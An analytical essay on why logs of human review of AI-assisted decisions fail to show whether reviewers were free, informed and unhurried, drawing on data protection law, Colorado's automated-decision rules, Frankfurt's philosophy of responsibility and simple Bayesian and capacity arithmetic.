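# Hidden pressures on human reviewers that records of oversight may omit

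## What a record of human review contains and what the law asks of it

Organisations that use AI to decide things about people, or to produce work that others will rely on, often appoint a reviewer to check the output. The reviewer approves, changes or rejects each output, usually before it takes effect. Software stores a record of the review, typically a name, a time, a decision and sometimes a reason. Regulators, courts and the people affected seldom see a review happen, so they depend on the record. So do auditors, who check from outside the review process whether the reviews were real. But an entry can be accurate in every field and still leave out why the reviewer decided as she did.

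Suppose two caseworkers in a housing office must each confirm or reject an AI system's recommendation to stop a tenant's benefit. Each log entry gives the caseworker's name and records that the file was opened at 14:02 and closed at 14:06, with the recommendation "stop payment", the decision "confirmed" and the reason "agree with assessment". The first caseworker read the tenancy agreement and bank statements, found the undeclared income that the system had flagged, and agreed. The second had heard from her manager that morning that the queue had to be empty by five. She opened the file, took a phone call, and confirmed the recommendation without checking it, though it may well have been right. Nobody falsified either entry, and the two differ only in the names and case numbers.

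### The entry, field by field

The reviewer's name establishes rather little, although it is the part of the record people tend to trust most. An auditor can learn from it which account confirmed the case and, unless passwords were shared, who confirmed it. She can't learn whether that person was trained for this kind of case or could reject anything without someone else's approval. A job title helps a bit, but a "senior caseworker" may be able to overrule the system alone in one office and need a manager's countersignature in another.

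An auditor can use the opening and closing timestamps to calculate how long a file stayed open, which is the most time the reviewer could have spent looking at it on that screen. A nine-second entry for forty pages of bank statements is strong evidence against a full reading, unless the caseworker had already gone through the papers at her desk. Longer times are nearly useless as evidence, since a caseworker who had the file open for four minutes could have spent them reading or on the phone. If a system stores only the closing time, an auditor can still compare successive closings from one account. Sixty confirmations in an hour leave an average of one minute each.

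Without the AI's recommendation in the log, nobody can tell whether the reviewer agreed with it. A decision that departs from the recommendation is an override, and the override rate is the share of reviewed outputs that reviewers change or reject. This rate is easy to compute but hard to interpret. Even a log that holds the recommendation word for word may not show the order of events. A caseworker who forms her own view before reading the recommendation leaves the same entry as one who reads it first and then looks for support. It also matters which version of the system was running and which documents loaded. If an attachment failed to open during the review, the reviewer approved something different from what the auditor later sees.

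The decision field shows which button the reviewer pressed, but not what pressing another would have involved. Confirming might take one click while rejecting opens a two-page form and alerts the manager, yet the field would show the same "confirmed" as in an office where both choices take one click. The field also doesn't show whether a colleague later reversed the decision in a different system.

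The reason is potentially the most informative field, but its value depends entirely on what the reviewer wrote. If she wrote that the March rent receipt contradicts the tenant's declared address, and the AI's summary never mentioned a receipt, an auditor can be fairly sure that somebody opened the documents. But she could write "Agree with assessment" without reviewing the case at all. A reason picked from a menu isn't much better, and a fluent paragraph is somewhat weaker evidence than it used to be, because an AI tool can now write one in a second.

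The record also has no field for the manager's instruction to empty the queue, the length of the queue, or what happened to the last caseworker who rejected a run of recommendations. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that the graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed in October 2026 on Colorado's draft rules for automated decisions, proposes recording what human reviewers actually considered. Such records would distinguish the two caseworkers more reliably than a timestamp does, since one considered two documents and the other considered nothing, but they would still omit the manager's instruction.

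### What a reviewer needs in order to refuse

The second caseworker's freedom to say no depends on several conditions. She needs the authority to reject a recommendation under the office's rules, and enough time to find a ground for rejecting it before she has to decide. She has to understand the case and the system well enough to notice a mistake, and to know that she may reject the recommendation. She must also be able to bear the consequences of refusing, such as a lost bonus, worse shifts or a manager's displeasure. Finally, her refusal has to change the outcome for the tenant, rather than delay it by a day until a colleague confirms the same case.

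Strength in one of these parts doesn't make up for the lack of another. A caseworker with full authority, an empty queue and twenty years' experience still isn't free if she will lose her job for a rejection. Even a caseworker who can reject without penalty has no effect on the outcome if the office reverses every rejection.

Whether a reviewer was free to act depends mostly on what would have happened if she had refused, and an approval entry covers a case in which she did not. An auditor has decent evidence of that freedom if he finds that the same reviewer refused in an earlier, similar case, that the refusal stood, and that she faced no reprisal. Approvals alone can't provide this evidence, however many there are.

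*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, by Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024), gives a similar list of four conditions for a person to oversee an AI system effectively. The overseer needs causal power, meaning the ability to change the system's behavior or its effects, and epistemic access, meaning a good enough understanding of the system and the situation. She needs self-control, so that she can decide what to do and carry it through, which fatigue or distraction may prevent. She also needs fitting intentions, meaning that she must actually intend to do the job the role exists for.

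The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its TechDispatch paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists twelve mistaken assumptions about oversight. Two concern the technology, namely that a system will only ever operate within predetermined conditions and that it will hand control to a human when a case is unusual. Seven concern how people and machines work together, including the beliefs that automation doesn't influence human judgement and that a decision isn't automated if a human supervisor is present. The other three are that the people involved know what to do, are able to do it and have fitting intentions. Sterz also uses the phrase "fitting intentions", and the paper takes its definition of oversight from her group's work. The three lists pair up roughly as follows.

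| Part of freedom to act | Nearest condition in Sterz and colleagues | Nearest mistaken assumption in TechDispatch |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Causal power | Operators possess the authority to decide |
| Time | Self-control, epistemic access | Operators are able to do the task |
| Knowledge | Epistemic access | Operators know what to do |
| Bearable cost of refusing | None of its own | None of its own |
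| Effect of a refusal | Causal power | Operators have adequate means of overriding the system |

The scheme of Sterz and colleagues accounts for the cost in the fourth row only indirectly. A caseworker who fears losing shifts may stop trying to catch errors, and so lack fitting intentions, or she may keep trying but fail to press the button, and so lack self-control. Either way, the fault appears to lie with the caseworker, even though someone else decides her shifts. TechDispatch comes closer to the cause by recommending that organisations provide stable, healthy and fair working conditions and sufficient time for review.

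Freedom to act also doesn't guarantee good oversight. A reviewer may have all five parts of it and still follow the machine too readily, a tendency known as automation bias, or overrule it when it was right. TechDispatch rejects the assumption that people and machines necessarily work better together. It defines oversight as "meaningful" when a person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions, and "effective" when it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. No single entry could show that oversight met either definition, because an auditor would have to know what the decisions would have been without the reviewer.

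### Pressure, misunderstanding, and what lies outside the log

Three different troubles can sit behind the same "confirmed", and they call for different remedies.

Pressure is anything that makes one decision worse for the reviewer than another for reasons unrelated to the merits of the case. The manager's deadline counts if a rejection takes twenty minutes of paperwork and a confirmation takes a second, because confirming then makes the deadline easier to meet. A deadline that affected both answers equally would be a different problem, because the caseworker would review badly without favoring either answer. Pressure can arise without ill will and without anyone noticing it, since the two-page rejection form may simply be old.

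A reviewer may misunderstand her task without being under any pressure. She may believe that "confirm" means "I have seen this" and that a specialist makes the actual decision later, or that the system has already checked a tenant's income against tax records when it hasn't. Training might correct these misunderstandings, but paying her more or shortening her queue won't. A misunderstanding can also have the same effect as pressure, since a reviewer who wrongly believes that rejections count against her will act much as if they did.

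Other influences on the outcome don't affect the reviewer's thinking. Someone decided months earlier which cases would go to a human, and at what score. Someone may also have settled the case by telephone before the reviewer opened the file, or may overturn her decision afterwards. Even if she has enough time, is well informed and is secure in her job, her review can be meaningless because other people made the choices that mattered. An auditor won't discover this by studying her or her entry in the record.

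### Britain and the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company that can show that a human made the decision avoids this restriction, so it has a reason to keep a record of that decision.

Uber closed several drivers' accounts after its systems flagged suspected fraud, and maintained that members of its risk team had examined the cases and made the decisions. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it in April 2023 because Uber had failed to show that the staff's role was much more than symbolic. Uber had not established that anyone spoke with the drivers before their accounts were closed, or explained what qualifications or knowledge the staff had. The court was willing to believe that employees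 had handled the files, but it required Uber to provide evidence of what they were able to do.

Britain has since written a similar idea into statute. Article 22A of the UK GDPR, which the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 inserted and which has been in force since February 2026, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". *What is ADM?*, draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, asks in its version of 31 March 2026 whether a system is making a decision about a person, whether the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and whether it lacks meaningful human involvement. If all three answers are yes, the special rules apply. The guidance advises organisations to consider the questions together, since anyone who misidentifies the decision will probably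 look for human involvement at the wrong point.

The regulator, the ICO, set out a working test for the third question in a report on recruitment, *Meaningful human involvement*. Involvement is meaningful if a person has real influence over the decision before it applies and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. A person who applies the system's result without considering whether it was appropriate does not meet the test. Nor do people who designed or configured the scoring model, because they did their work before any particular candidate applied.

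The report draws on the ICO's dealings with more than 30 employers. Most believed their automated tools only supported decisions. They required hiring managers to look at candidates' scores, usually on a dashboard, and select by hand who went forward, and they counted this as human involvement. The ICO concluded from the evidence it saw that employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions. Managers with many applications focused on the top scores and were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates, and employers could not consistently show how they had guarded against this.

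One of the report's case studies resembles the example of the two caseworkers. A tool marks candidates red, amber or green and gives the manager each candidate's answers. She has been trained to review every score, but she concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The regulator treats the red rejections as solely automated, although she clicked on each one. She may therefore have meaningfully reviewed one candidate but not another in the same afternoon, using the same screen. If the employer records only that a trained manager with full access to the answers made a manual selection, the record will be accurate for both candidates but will not show which of them received a meaningful review.

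This finding is limited to employers in one line of business who dealt with the regulator, and the page gives no count of how many decisions failed the test. It does show that employers can sincerely believe human review is taking place when it isn't. To fix this, employers can either give every candidate meaningful human involvement or accept that the decisions are automated and apply the safeguards the law requires for them, which include a way for the candidate to obtain human intervention and contest the result.

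The EU's AI Act differs in making human oversight a duty rather than a way to avoid one. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This wording clearly covers authority and knowledge. "Support" might include enough time, but only a generous reading of the wording would include protection from severe consequences for refusing to approve an output.

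The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force that July and postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation.

### Colorado's presumption

California's rules give human review more weight than Colorado's do. Under California's privacy regulations, a business need not let people opt out of automated decisions if they can appeal to a human with authority to overturn the result, according to the National Law Review's *Deadline Approaches for Complying With California Rules on Automated Decision-making Technology*. Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, which became law in May 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers any tool whose output is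 more than a trivial factor in a consequential decision, such as one about a job or a loan. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026), a law firm note, stresses that the act has no general exception for outputs that a human reviews.

The person who made a decision can always deny that a score influenced it, so influence is hard to establish. The rules that the Colorado Department of Law adopted on 19 November 2026 address this problem with a presumption. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruiter's newsletter, quotes the adopted text. Under Rule 6.2, if a tool produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person, and the employer reviews it before or during the decision, the state presumes that the output materially influenced the decision. The employer may rebut this presumption with evidence.

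The rules include a worked example from hiring. A manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate, and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because she saw the score while deciding, but she can probably rebut it if she can produce evidence of her own review. If she instead hires the top name on a ranked list and looks at nothing else, she cannot rebut it.

According to Staney, the evidence should show that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information other than the tool's output, had the time reasonably necessary to do so, had authority to conduct her own review, and had expertise in the subject. The employer may also show that it made a decision inconsistent with the tool's output. Most of this evidence concerns the reviewer's circumstances, and very little of it would appear in an ordinary log entry. In the housing office, the first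 caseworker could meet such a standard only if she had kept notes, because an entry reading only "confirmed" at 14:06 would leave her no better placed than her colleague.

Businesses disliked the presumption. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, responded to the interim draft of October 2026 with *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), which asked the department to narrow the presumption to the statutory standard. The objection has some merit, because people do ignore some of the numbers they see, and a rule that assumes otherwise will cover some decisions that the score never affected. But only the employer knows how the decision was made. If a rejected candidate or the state had to prove that the score influenced it, they would have to rely on records that the employer designed. The presumption at least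 puts the burden on the party that could have kept better records.

The item about inconsistent decisions is a weak spot in the list of evidence. An employer could put a handful of overrides in easy cases on file while the hard cases went through unread. None of the items Staney reports covers the consequences a reviewer would have faced for refusing. A hiring manager may have had the time, rank and expertise to disagree with the tool, while clearly understanding that the firm, having paid for it, did not want her to.

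Colorado also requires a second kind of human review, which a person harmed by a covered decision may request afterward. According to Duane Morris' *Colorado's Proposed Rules Require Meaningful Human Review And Reconsideration Of Employment Decisions* (2026), the statute requires the employer to designate a reviewer with authority to approve, modify or override the decision. Under the adopted rules, on Staney's account, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and complete the review within 45, and AI may not assist in it. The right applies only to the extent that review is commercially reasonable. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) lists factors that affect this, including the possible harm to the consumer, the cost of the review and the availability of qualified staff. A company that declines must support its refusal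 with specific evidence. A shortage of reviewers may help excuse a company from reconsidering a decision, even though the same shortage is one of the likelier reasons for a hasty first review.

In early December 2026 the rules were adopted but not yet final. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), dated 27 November, the attorney general still had to issue a formal opinion, the department had to file the opinion and the rules with the secretary of state, and the rules would become final twenty days after publication. The AI company xAI is also challenging the Act in federal court, where an order bars the attorney general from enforcing it until 14 days after the judge rules on xAI's motion for an injunction. The company had 28 days from the adoption of the final rules to file that motion, or until 17 December if the count began on 19 November, though the firm notes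 that xAI might not file.

Even without the lawsuit, enforcement would probably be lenient at first. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) explains that until the end of 2030 he must generally give a business notice and 60 days to cure a violation before seeking penalties. His department has also said that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", though Crenshaw complains that it has neither defined that phrase nor bound itself to it. The department probably does not mean employers whose managers glance at red scores and click, honestly believing that they are reviewing them.

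## What an approval on file does and does not prove

A "confirmed" entry in a log doesn't by itself show that the reviewer could have said no or that the item she approved is sound, though readers usually want to infer something of the kind. She never objected, so the entry can't show that she was able to. It also doesn't show how often reviewers in her position approve faulty items, so her approval alone can't establish that this one is sound.

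### If she had objected

The argument about freedom has three premises.

1. An approval entry describes one event, in which a reviewer received an item and approved it.
2. Whether she was free to refuse depends on what would have happened if she had objected, including what it would have cost her and whether the objection would have stood.
3. Two reviews can leave identical entries even though an objection would have stood in one and failed in the other.

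It follows that an approval entry can't, by itself, establish that the reviewer was free to refuse.

Premise 1 is close to a definition, and premise 2 only restates part of what freedom to act means. A critic will therefore attack premise 3, probably by proposing a better log. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion thread on a European Commission website, Phiri (2026) lists what an organisation should be able to show six months after a clinician overrides an AI system, including what the clinician saw and whether intervention was possible at that moment. One commenter, Royce Priem, replies that some of these facts exist only at the moment of decision and are lost unless software captures them then. These are practitioners' opinions rather than findings, but Priem's point about timing seems right.

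A log of that kind would show an auditor that some reviews were empty, for example because the "reject" button was inactive or the payment had stopped an hour earlier. But no software can record what a manager would have done if the reviewer had refused, so premise 3 still holds.

### The manager who never has to act

Philosophers have argued about a similar case for more than fifty years. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) attacked the principle, which almost everyone accepted at the time, that a person is morally responsible for what he did only if he could have done otherwise. In his example, Black wants Jones to do a certain thing but prefers not to reveal this. He watches Jones make up his mind and will intervene with a threat, a potion or hypnosis only if Jones is about to decide the other way. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants,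 so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but Frankfurt argues that he is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black, because Black's readiness to interfere played no part in what Jones did.

Something similar could happen in the housing office. A caseworker reads a tenant's bank statements, finds the undeclared income and confirms the recommendation to stop the benefit. Her manager has a monthly target for stopped payments and has privately decided to reverse any rejection before it takes effect. Because she confirms, he has nothing to reverse and nobody learns of his plan.

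The caseworker had time, was careful, and meant what she entered. By Frankfurt's reasoning she is fully responsible for the approval, and if she misread the statements she can't blame a manager who did nothing. But the office lacked a safeguard, because if the statements had cleared the tenant and she had rejected the recommendation, the benefit would have stopped anyway. An auditor can consistently hold her responsible for the decision and also conclude that the office had no working oversight.

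The office version is easier to accept than the original because it doesn't depend on a theory of free will. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* sets out a common reply to Frankfurt, the "flicker of freedom" response. On this view, Black needs some early sign that Jones is about to decide differently, and Jones could have given that sign, so he had a slim alternative after all. Other critics reject Frankfurt's whole strategy. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* maintains that his stories should change nobody's mind, even though it was written by a compatibilist, someone who thinks that free will can exist even if earlier causes determine everything people do. The caseworker has far more than a flicker, because she could have pressed "reject", although that wouldn't have helped the tenant.

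Frankfurt also describes three men who act under the same threat, and his examples can be applied to caseworkers. Suppose the manager openly tells three caseworkers that anyone who rejects a case this week will lose her Saturday shifts, and all three confirm. The first is stubborn and would have rejected a bad file despite the threat. The second panics and confirms without thinking about the file. The third reads the file, agrees with the recommendation and confirms for that reason, though she would have given in to the threat if the file had been bad. Frankfurt holds the third fully responsible, but concedes that outsiders would find it very hard to know why she confirmed.

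For an outsider assessing the file, the stubborn caseworker's approval is as strong evidence as it would have been without the threat, so pressure doesn't automatically make an approval worthless. The third caseworker's approval was honest, but it is much weaker evidence because she would have approved a bad file too.

### Responding to reasons, and knowing

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed Frankfurt's idea into a theory of control. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, summarises it by distinguishing regulative control, which requires real access to alternatives, from guidance control, which doesn't. A person has guidance control when her action comes from a process that is her own and responds to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza (2012), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter from their 1998 book, begin with a weak version of this responsiveness and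 move to a "moderate" one, which requires a more orderly pattern in recognising reasons than in acting on them.

The theory locates responsibility in what actually happened, but Fischer says that facts about non-actual situations still matter because they determine what kind of process the actual one was. Whether the caseworker was responding to the bank statements depends partly on what she would have done with different ones, and the logged approval doesn't establish that.

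Guidance control is also too low a standard for oversight. The third caseworker probably has it, because she approved the file after reading it honestly, and the same kind of reading would have led her to reject a bad file if no threat had intervened. Someone assessing blame can reasonably ignore the threat because it didn't affect her decision, but an auditor has to consider it because, in this office, she would also have faced the threat when reviewing a bad file.

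The philosopher Robert Nozick comes closer to the auditor's problem. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), he proposed that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. An auditor might see a final decision in the log to stop the tenant's payment and believe, on that basis, that the payment should have stopped. With that manager in charge, the log would have contained the same decision if the tenant had been innocent, and the auditor would have believed the same thing. So by Nozick's condition the auditor doesn't know that the payment should have stopped, even though the belief is true and the caseworker did her job well.

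The condition is controversial as a general account of knowledge, and it is stricter than an audit needs. Auditors can tolerate some chance that a faulty item would have been approved, but they need to know how large that chance is.

### Two logs with the same approval rate

The likelihood ratio measures how much more often a reviewer approves sound items than faulty ones:

likelihood ratio = P(approve | sound) / P(approve | faulty)

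P(approve | sound) is the probability that the reviewer approves an item, given that it is sound. If the ratio of this to P(approve | faulty) is 1, she approves sound and faulty items equally often, so an outsider can learn nothing from her approval about whether an item is sound. The ratio is 1 for a reviewer who approves everything and for one who decides by tossing a coin.

The statistical argument also has three premises.

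1. An approval is evidence that an item is sound only to the extent that the likelihood ratio exceeds 1.
2. The share of approved items that are faulty depends on this ratio and on how many items were faulty before review.
3. Very different combinations of the two can produce the same approval rate.

An approval rate therefore can't tell an outsider how many faulty items got through.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the second premise. The share of approved items that are faulty equals the faulty items approved, divided by all items approved:

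P(faulty | approve) = P(approve | faulty) × P(faulty) / [P(approve | faulty) × P(faulty) + P(approve | sound) × P(sound)]

Dividing the top and bottom by P(approve | faulty) leaves a simpler expression:

P(faulty | approve) = P(faulty) / [P(faulty) + likelihood ratio × P(sound)]

When the ratio is 1, the denominator equals 1, so the faulty share is the same after review as before. As the ratio grows, the faulty share after review shrinks towards zero.

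In an invented example, two offices each review 10,000 items. Reviewers in the first office are free of pressure, and 5% of the items they receive are faulty. Reviewers in the second work under pressure, and 20% of the items they receive are faulty.

| | Free reviewers | Pressured reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound items received | 9,500 | 8,000 |
| Sound items approved | 9,405 (99%) | 7,920 (99%) |
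| Faulty items received | 500 | 2,000 |
| Faulty items approved | 95 (19%) | 1,580 (79%) |
| All items approved | 9,500 (95%) | 9,500 (95%) |
| Likelihood ratio | 5.2 | 1.25 |
| Faulty share of approved items | 1% | 16.6% |

Both logs show a 95% approval rate and 500 rejections, but about one in a hundred approved items is faulty in the first office, compared with about one in six in the second.

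Checking the rejections wouldn't help either. Of the free reviewers' 500 rejections, 405 (81%) were of faulty items. The pressured reviewers were correct in 420 of theirs (84%). An auditor who re-examined only the rejected items would conclude that the pressured office was slightly better. Its reviewers rejected many faulty items because they received so many, but they approved the other 1,580.

Pressure explains only part of the gap, because the pressured office also received worse material. If only 5% of its items had been faulty, its reviewers would have approved 98% of everything, and about 4% of the approved items would have been faulty. So in this example pressure alone multiplies the faulty share of approved items by four, and the poorer input accounts for the rest. The numbers were chosen so that both offices approve 95% of items, but the problem can arise without an exact match.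 An approval rate depends on three unknowns (the share of submitted items that are faulty and the two approval probabilities), and nobody can work these out from the rate alone.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) make the same point without the arithmetic in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*. They write that when reviewers approve most outputs unchanged, the model may be strong or the review may be ceremonial, and that nobody should conflate the two. They use the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer appears to be in charge but cannot in practice judge independently. The paper is a perspective piece and does not estimate how common such arrangements are. An auditor could tell these two offices apart by planting items with known errors in the queue. The free reviewers would approve about 19 in every 100 of them, and the pressured reviewers about 79.

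### Why more approvals may add nothing

If an organisation cites thousands of approvals, or three signatures on every item, as stronger evidence than a single approval, it is assuming that each approval adds fresh evidence.

The thousands of approvals don't help an auditor decide whether the reviewers in this office are free or pressured. In the example, any given entry has a 95% chance of being an approval in either case, so the odds between the two stay the same however many entries the auditor reads.

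Three signatures on one item are weaker evidence when the reviewers share a pressure. If three free reviewers judge an item separately, their likelihood ratios multiply, so three ratios of 5.2 combine to about 141. This multiplication is valid only if, given that the item is sound or given that it is faulty, one reviewer's decision gives no further clue to another's. A shared pressure breaks this condition. Suppose that on one day in ten the manager needs the queue empty and all three reviewers approve whatever they receive, while on the other nine days they judge freely. The chance of three approvals is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19³, or about 10.6%, if the item is faulty, and about 97.3% if it is sound. The combined ratio is roughly 9 rather than 141.

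Adding signatures can't fix this. Even if a hundred people sign, a faulty item still gets every signature on the one day in ten when the pressure applies, so the combined ratio can never exceed 10. More generally, if a common pressure has probability *p* of making everyone approve, the ratio can't exceed 1/*p*, however many people sign. An organisation that wants its approvals to be stronger evidence has to make the common pressure rarer or find a reviewer it doesn't affect.

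### Few complaints, much fear

Auditors who distrust approvals may turn to complaints instead, but reviewers under pressure might not report it. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) analyses a game that explains why. A principal wants to stop wrongdoing by an agent. A monitor can send the principal a message about it, which the principal can't verify, and the principal then decides whether to intervene. The agent can credibly threaten to punish the monitor if an intervention follows. In the housing office, the auditor would be the principal, the manager the agent and the caseworker the monitor.

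A simplified example with invented sums shows the mechanism. Suppose telling the auditor the truth is worth £100 to the caseworker, whether or not an inspection follows. The auditor inspects after every complaint and at no other time. The manager warns the caseworker that an inspection will cost her £150 in lost overtime, so she keeps quiet and no inspection comes. The manager never has to carry out his threat and, like Black, gets his way without acting. The auditor's perfect responsiveness made this easy, because the manager could have inferred from any inspection that she had talked.

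Suppose the auditor instead inspects after 70% of complaints and in 30% of the cases where nobody complains. Complaining then raises the chance of an inspection by 40 percentage points, so the threat adds only £60 to her expected losses, and she complains. To silence her, the manager would have to threaten more than £250. He would also have to carry out the threat in 30% of the cases where she kept quiet as he wanted. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that successful policies must "garble" the monitor's information in this way and can't respond to it fully. The drawback is that the auditor doesn't inspect after some true complaints and inspects some offices for no reason.

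Under this model, a low number of complaints is also hard to interpret. Take two organisations with 100 reviewers each and two complaints a year. In one, four reviewers are under pressure and half of them complain. In the other, forty are under pressure and only one in twenty dares to complain. The number of complaints depends on fear as well as wrongdoing, and fear depends partly on what auditors do with complaints. Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that a principal can still use unverifiable messages, such as complaints, to judge whether a policy works, as long as the design allows for the policy's effect on those messages. For instance, a rise in complaints after reviewers gain a new protection could be a good sign.

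Some field evidence suggests that fear keeps many people from reporting wrongdoing. For *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) surveyed workers at a large Bangladeshi garment manufacturer by telephone. For some workers, the survey automatically recorded a random subset of answers as complaints, so that anyone with a complaint on record could plausibly deny having made it. Compared with direct questions, this raised reports of physical harassment by 290% from a base of 1.5%, sexual harassment by 271% from 1.8%, and threatening behaviour by 45% from 9.9%. Deniability also makes false complaints safer, so some of the increase may be false reports. The study also covered only one firm, and it measured harassment rather than pressure on reviewers. Still, an employer who relied on the direct answers would have put physical harassment at about a quarter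 of the rate the protected answers suggested.

Having many potential complainants doesn't guarantee better information. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models one person who may abuse several others. When the punishment is large compared with what the abuser gains, each victim is more willing to report if she expects others to, but having abused one person makes the abuser less inclined to abuse another. A victim therefore has reason to think the others have nothing to report and won't back her up. In the model, victims' reports can become almost uninformative, and one remedy is a lighter punishment. The result probably doesn't fully apply to a manager who pressures everybody at once, because a caseworker who feels that pressure can guess that her colleagues feel it too, but she would still not want to be the only one to speak.

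A rejection in the log is a kind of report with the reviewer's name on it, and the manager can usually read the log as easily as the auditor can. Chassang and Padró i Miquel's reasoning implies that a record identifying every refusal also makes it easy to threaten whoever refuses.

### What repeated behaviour can establish

A critic could object that this reasoning would rule out too much. Nobody observes what would have happened, so if that prevents an auditor from learning what a reviewer would have done, it seems to prevent anyone from learning what would have happened in any other case. Yet engineers state the load a bridge can bear before a lorry of that weight has crossed it, and everyone knows that a wine glass is fragile without dropping it.

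The objection is correct about evidence in general, and Frankfurt's example depends on it. Black has to predict what Jones will decide, and Frankfurt suggests in a footnote how he might do so. Jones has often faced the same choice between A and B, and his face has always twitched when he was about to choose A and never when he was about to choose B. Black has learned what the twitch means by watching Jones make both choices. If Jones had always chosen B, he would never have twitched, and Black could not have learned the sign.

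An auditor with a log full of approvals is like someone who has only ever seen B. The premises above apply to one entry, or to many made under the same conditions, but they don't rule out learning from entries made under different conditions. Suppose a caseworker has rejected 40 of 600 recommendations over two years. She rejected some in busy weeks and some in quiet ones, under two different managers, and both before and after the monthly target was introduced. Nearly all of her rejections stood, and her shifts didn't change. That is good evidence that she would have rejected the next recommendation if she had found something wrong with it, and that her rejection would have counted. It also makes her approvals more believable.

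If approvals rise from 88% to 97% in the month a target for reviewers begins, while the AI system and the mix of cases stay the same, the target is a likely cause. Auditors have to check that both stayed the same, because a better model or an easier batch of cases would also raise approvals.

Even a good record of refusals is evidence only about conditions reasonably similar to those in which the reviewer refused. A manager may let forty small rejections stand because they don't affect him, then reverse the forty-first because it involves a thousand tenants. An auditor who wants to know whether a caseworker could have stopped the decision about those tenants needs to find a refusal that someone powerful did not want.

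## Too little time to review

A caseworker who is willing to reject a bad file still needs time to find out that it is bad. If she receives more files than she can read, she will confirm some of them unread, however fair her manager is and whatever she thinks of the AI system.

### More cases than hours

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the limit as an inequality. V is the number of items that arrive for review in a period, L is the reviewer time that one item needs at the depth the institution requires, and C is the reviewer time available in that period. Real review of everything is possible only if

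V × L ≤ C

When V × L exceeds C, some items go unread or all get less attention than they need. Naito calls this condition an uncalibrated hypothesis. The arithmetic is sound enough, but few institutions could say what L is for their own cases.

Suppose five caseworkers in the housing office each have six hours a day for reviews, or 300 hours in total over ten working days. Reading a case properly takes 15 minutes, so they can read 1,200 cases in that time, and they receive 600. Then the office extends the AI system to other benefits without hiring anyone, and the queue grows to 6,000 cases, which would take 1,500 hours to read. The caseworkers read 1,200 of them, picked more or less at random, and confirm the other 4,800 unread, which takes almost no time. Suppose also that 5% of the system's recommendations are faulty, and that a caseworker who reads a case properly spots four out of five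 faulty recommendations and never rejects a sound one.

| | Five caseworkers, short queue | Five caseworkers, long queue | 25 caseworkers, long queue, better AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases received | 600 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Cases read properly | 600 | 1,200 | 6,000 |
| Faulty recommendations received | 30 (5%) | 300 (5%) | 60 (1%) |
| Faulty recommendations rejected | 24 | 48 | 48 |
| Faulty recommendations confirmed | 6 | 252 | 12 |
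| Approval rate | 96% | 99.2% | 99.2% |

When the queue grew tenfold, the number of faulty recommendations that the five caseworkers confirmed grew 42-fold. Individual entries look the same as before. The approval rate rose, but a manager could easily take that as a sign that the AI system had improved, and point out that the team now catches twice as many errors. An office with 25 caseworkers and a much better system would produce the same 5,952 confirmations and 48 rejections. To tell the two offices apart, an auditor would need to know how many people reviewed the cases and how long a case takes. Opening and closing times would help, unless the caseworkers had many files open at once.

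Assuming that cases are picked at random is pessimistic. If the caseworkers could tell from the first screen which recommendations were doubtful, they could spend their 300 hours on those and might catch most of the faults. This is probably the best defence an overloaded team has, but it misses errors that look ordinary. Naito points out that somebody or something also has to do the sorting. If an AI system does it, the team depends on the kind of judgement it was supposed to check, and if people do it, they use up reviewing time.

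### Why the shortage favours confirming

A hurried caseworker is more likely to confirm a bad recommendation than to reject a good one. Even where the rejection form is short, she must find a fault before she can fill it in. If she runs out of time before finding one, she confirms the recommendation because she has nothing to write on the form.

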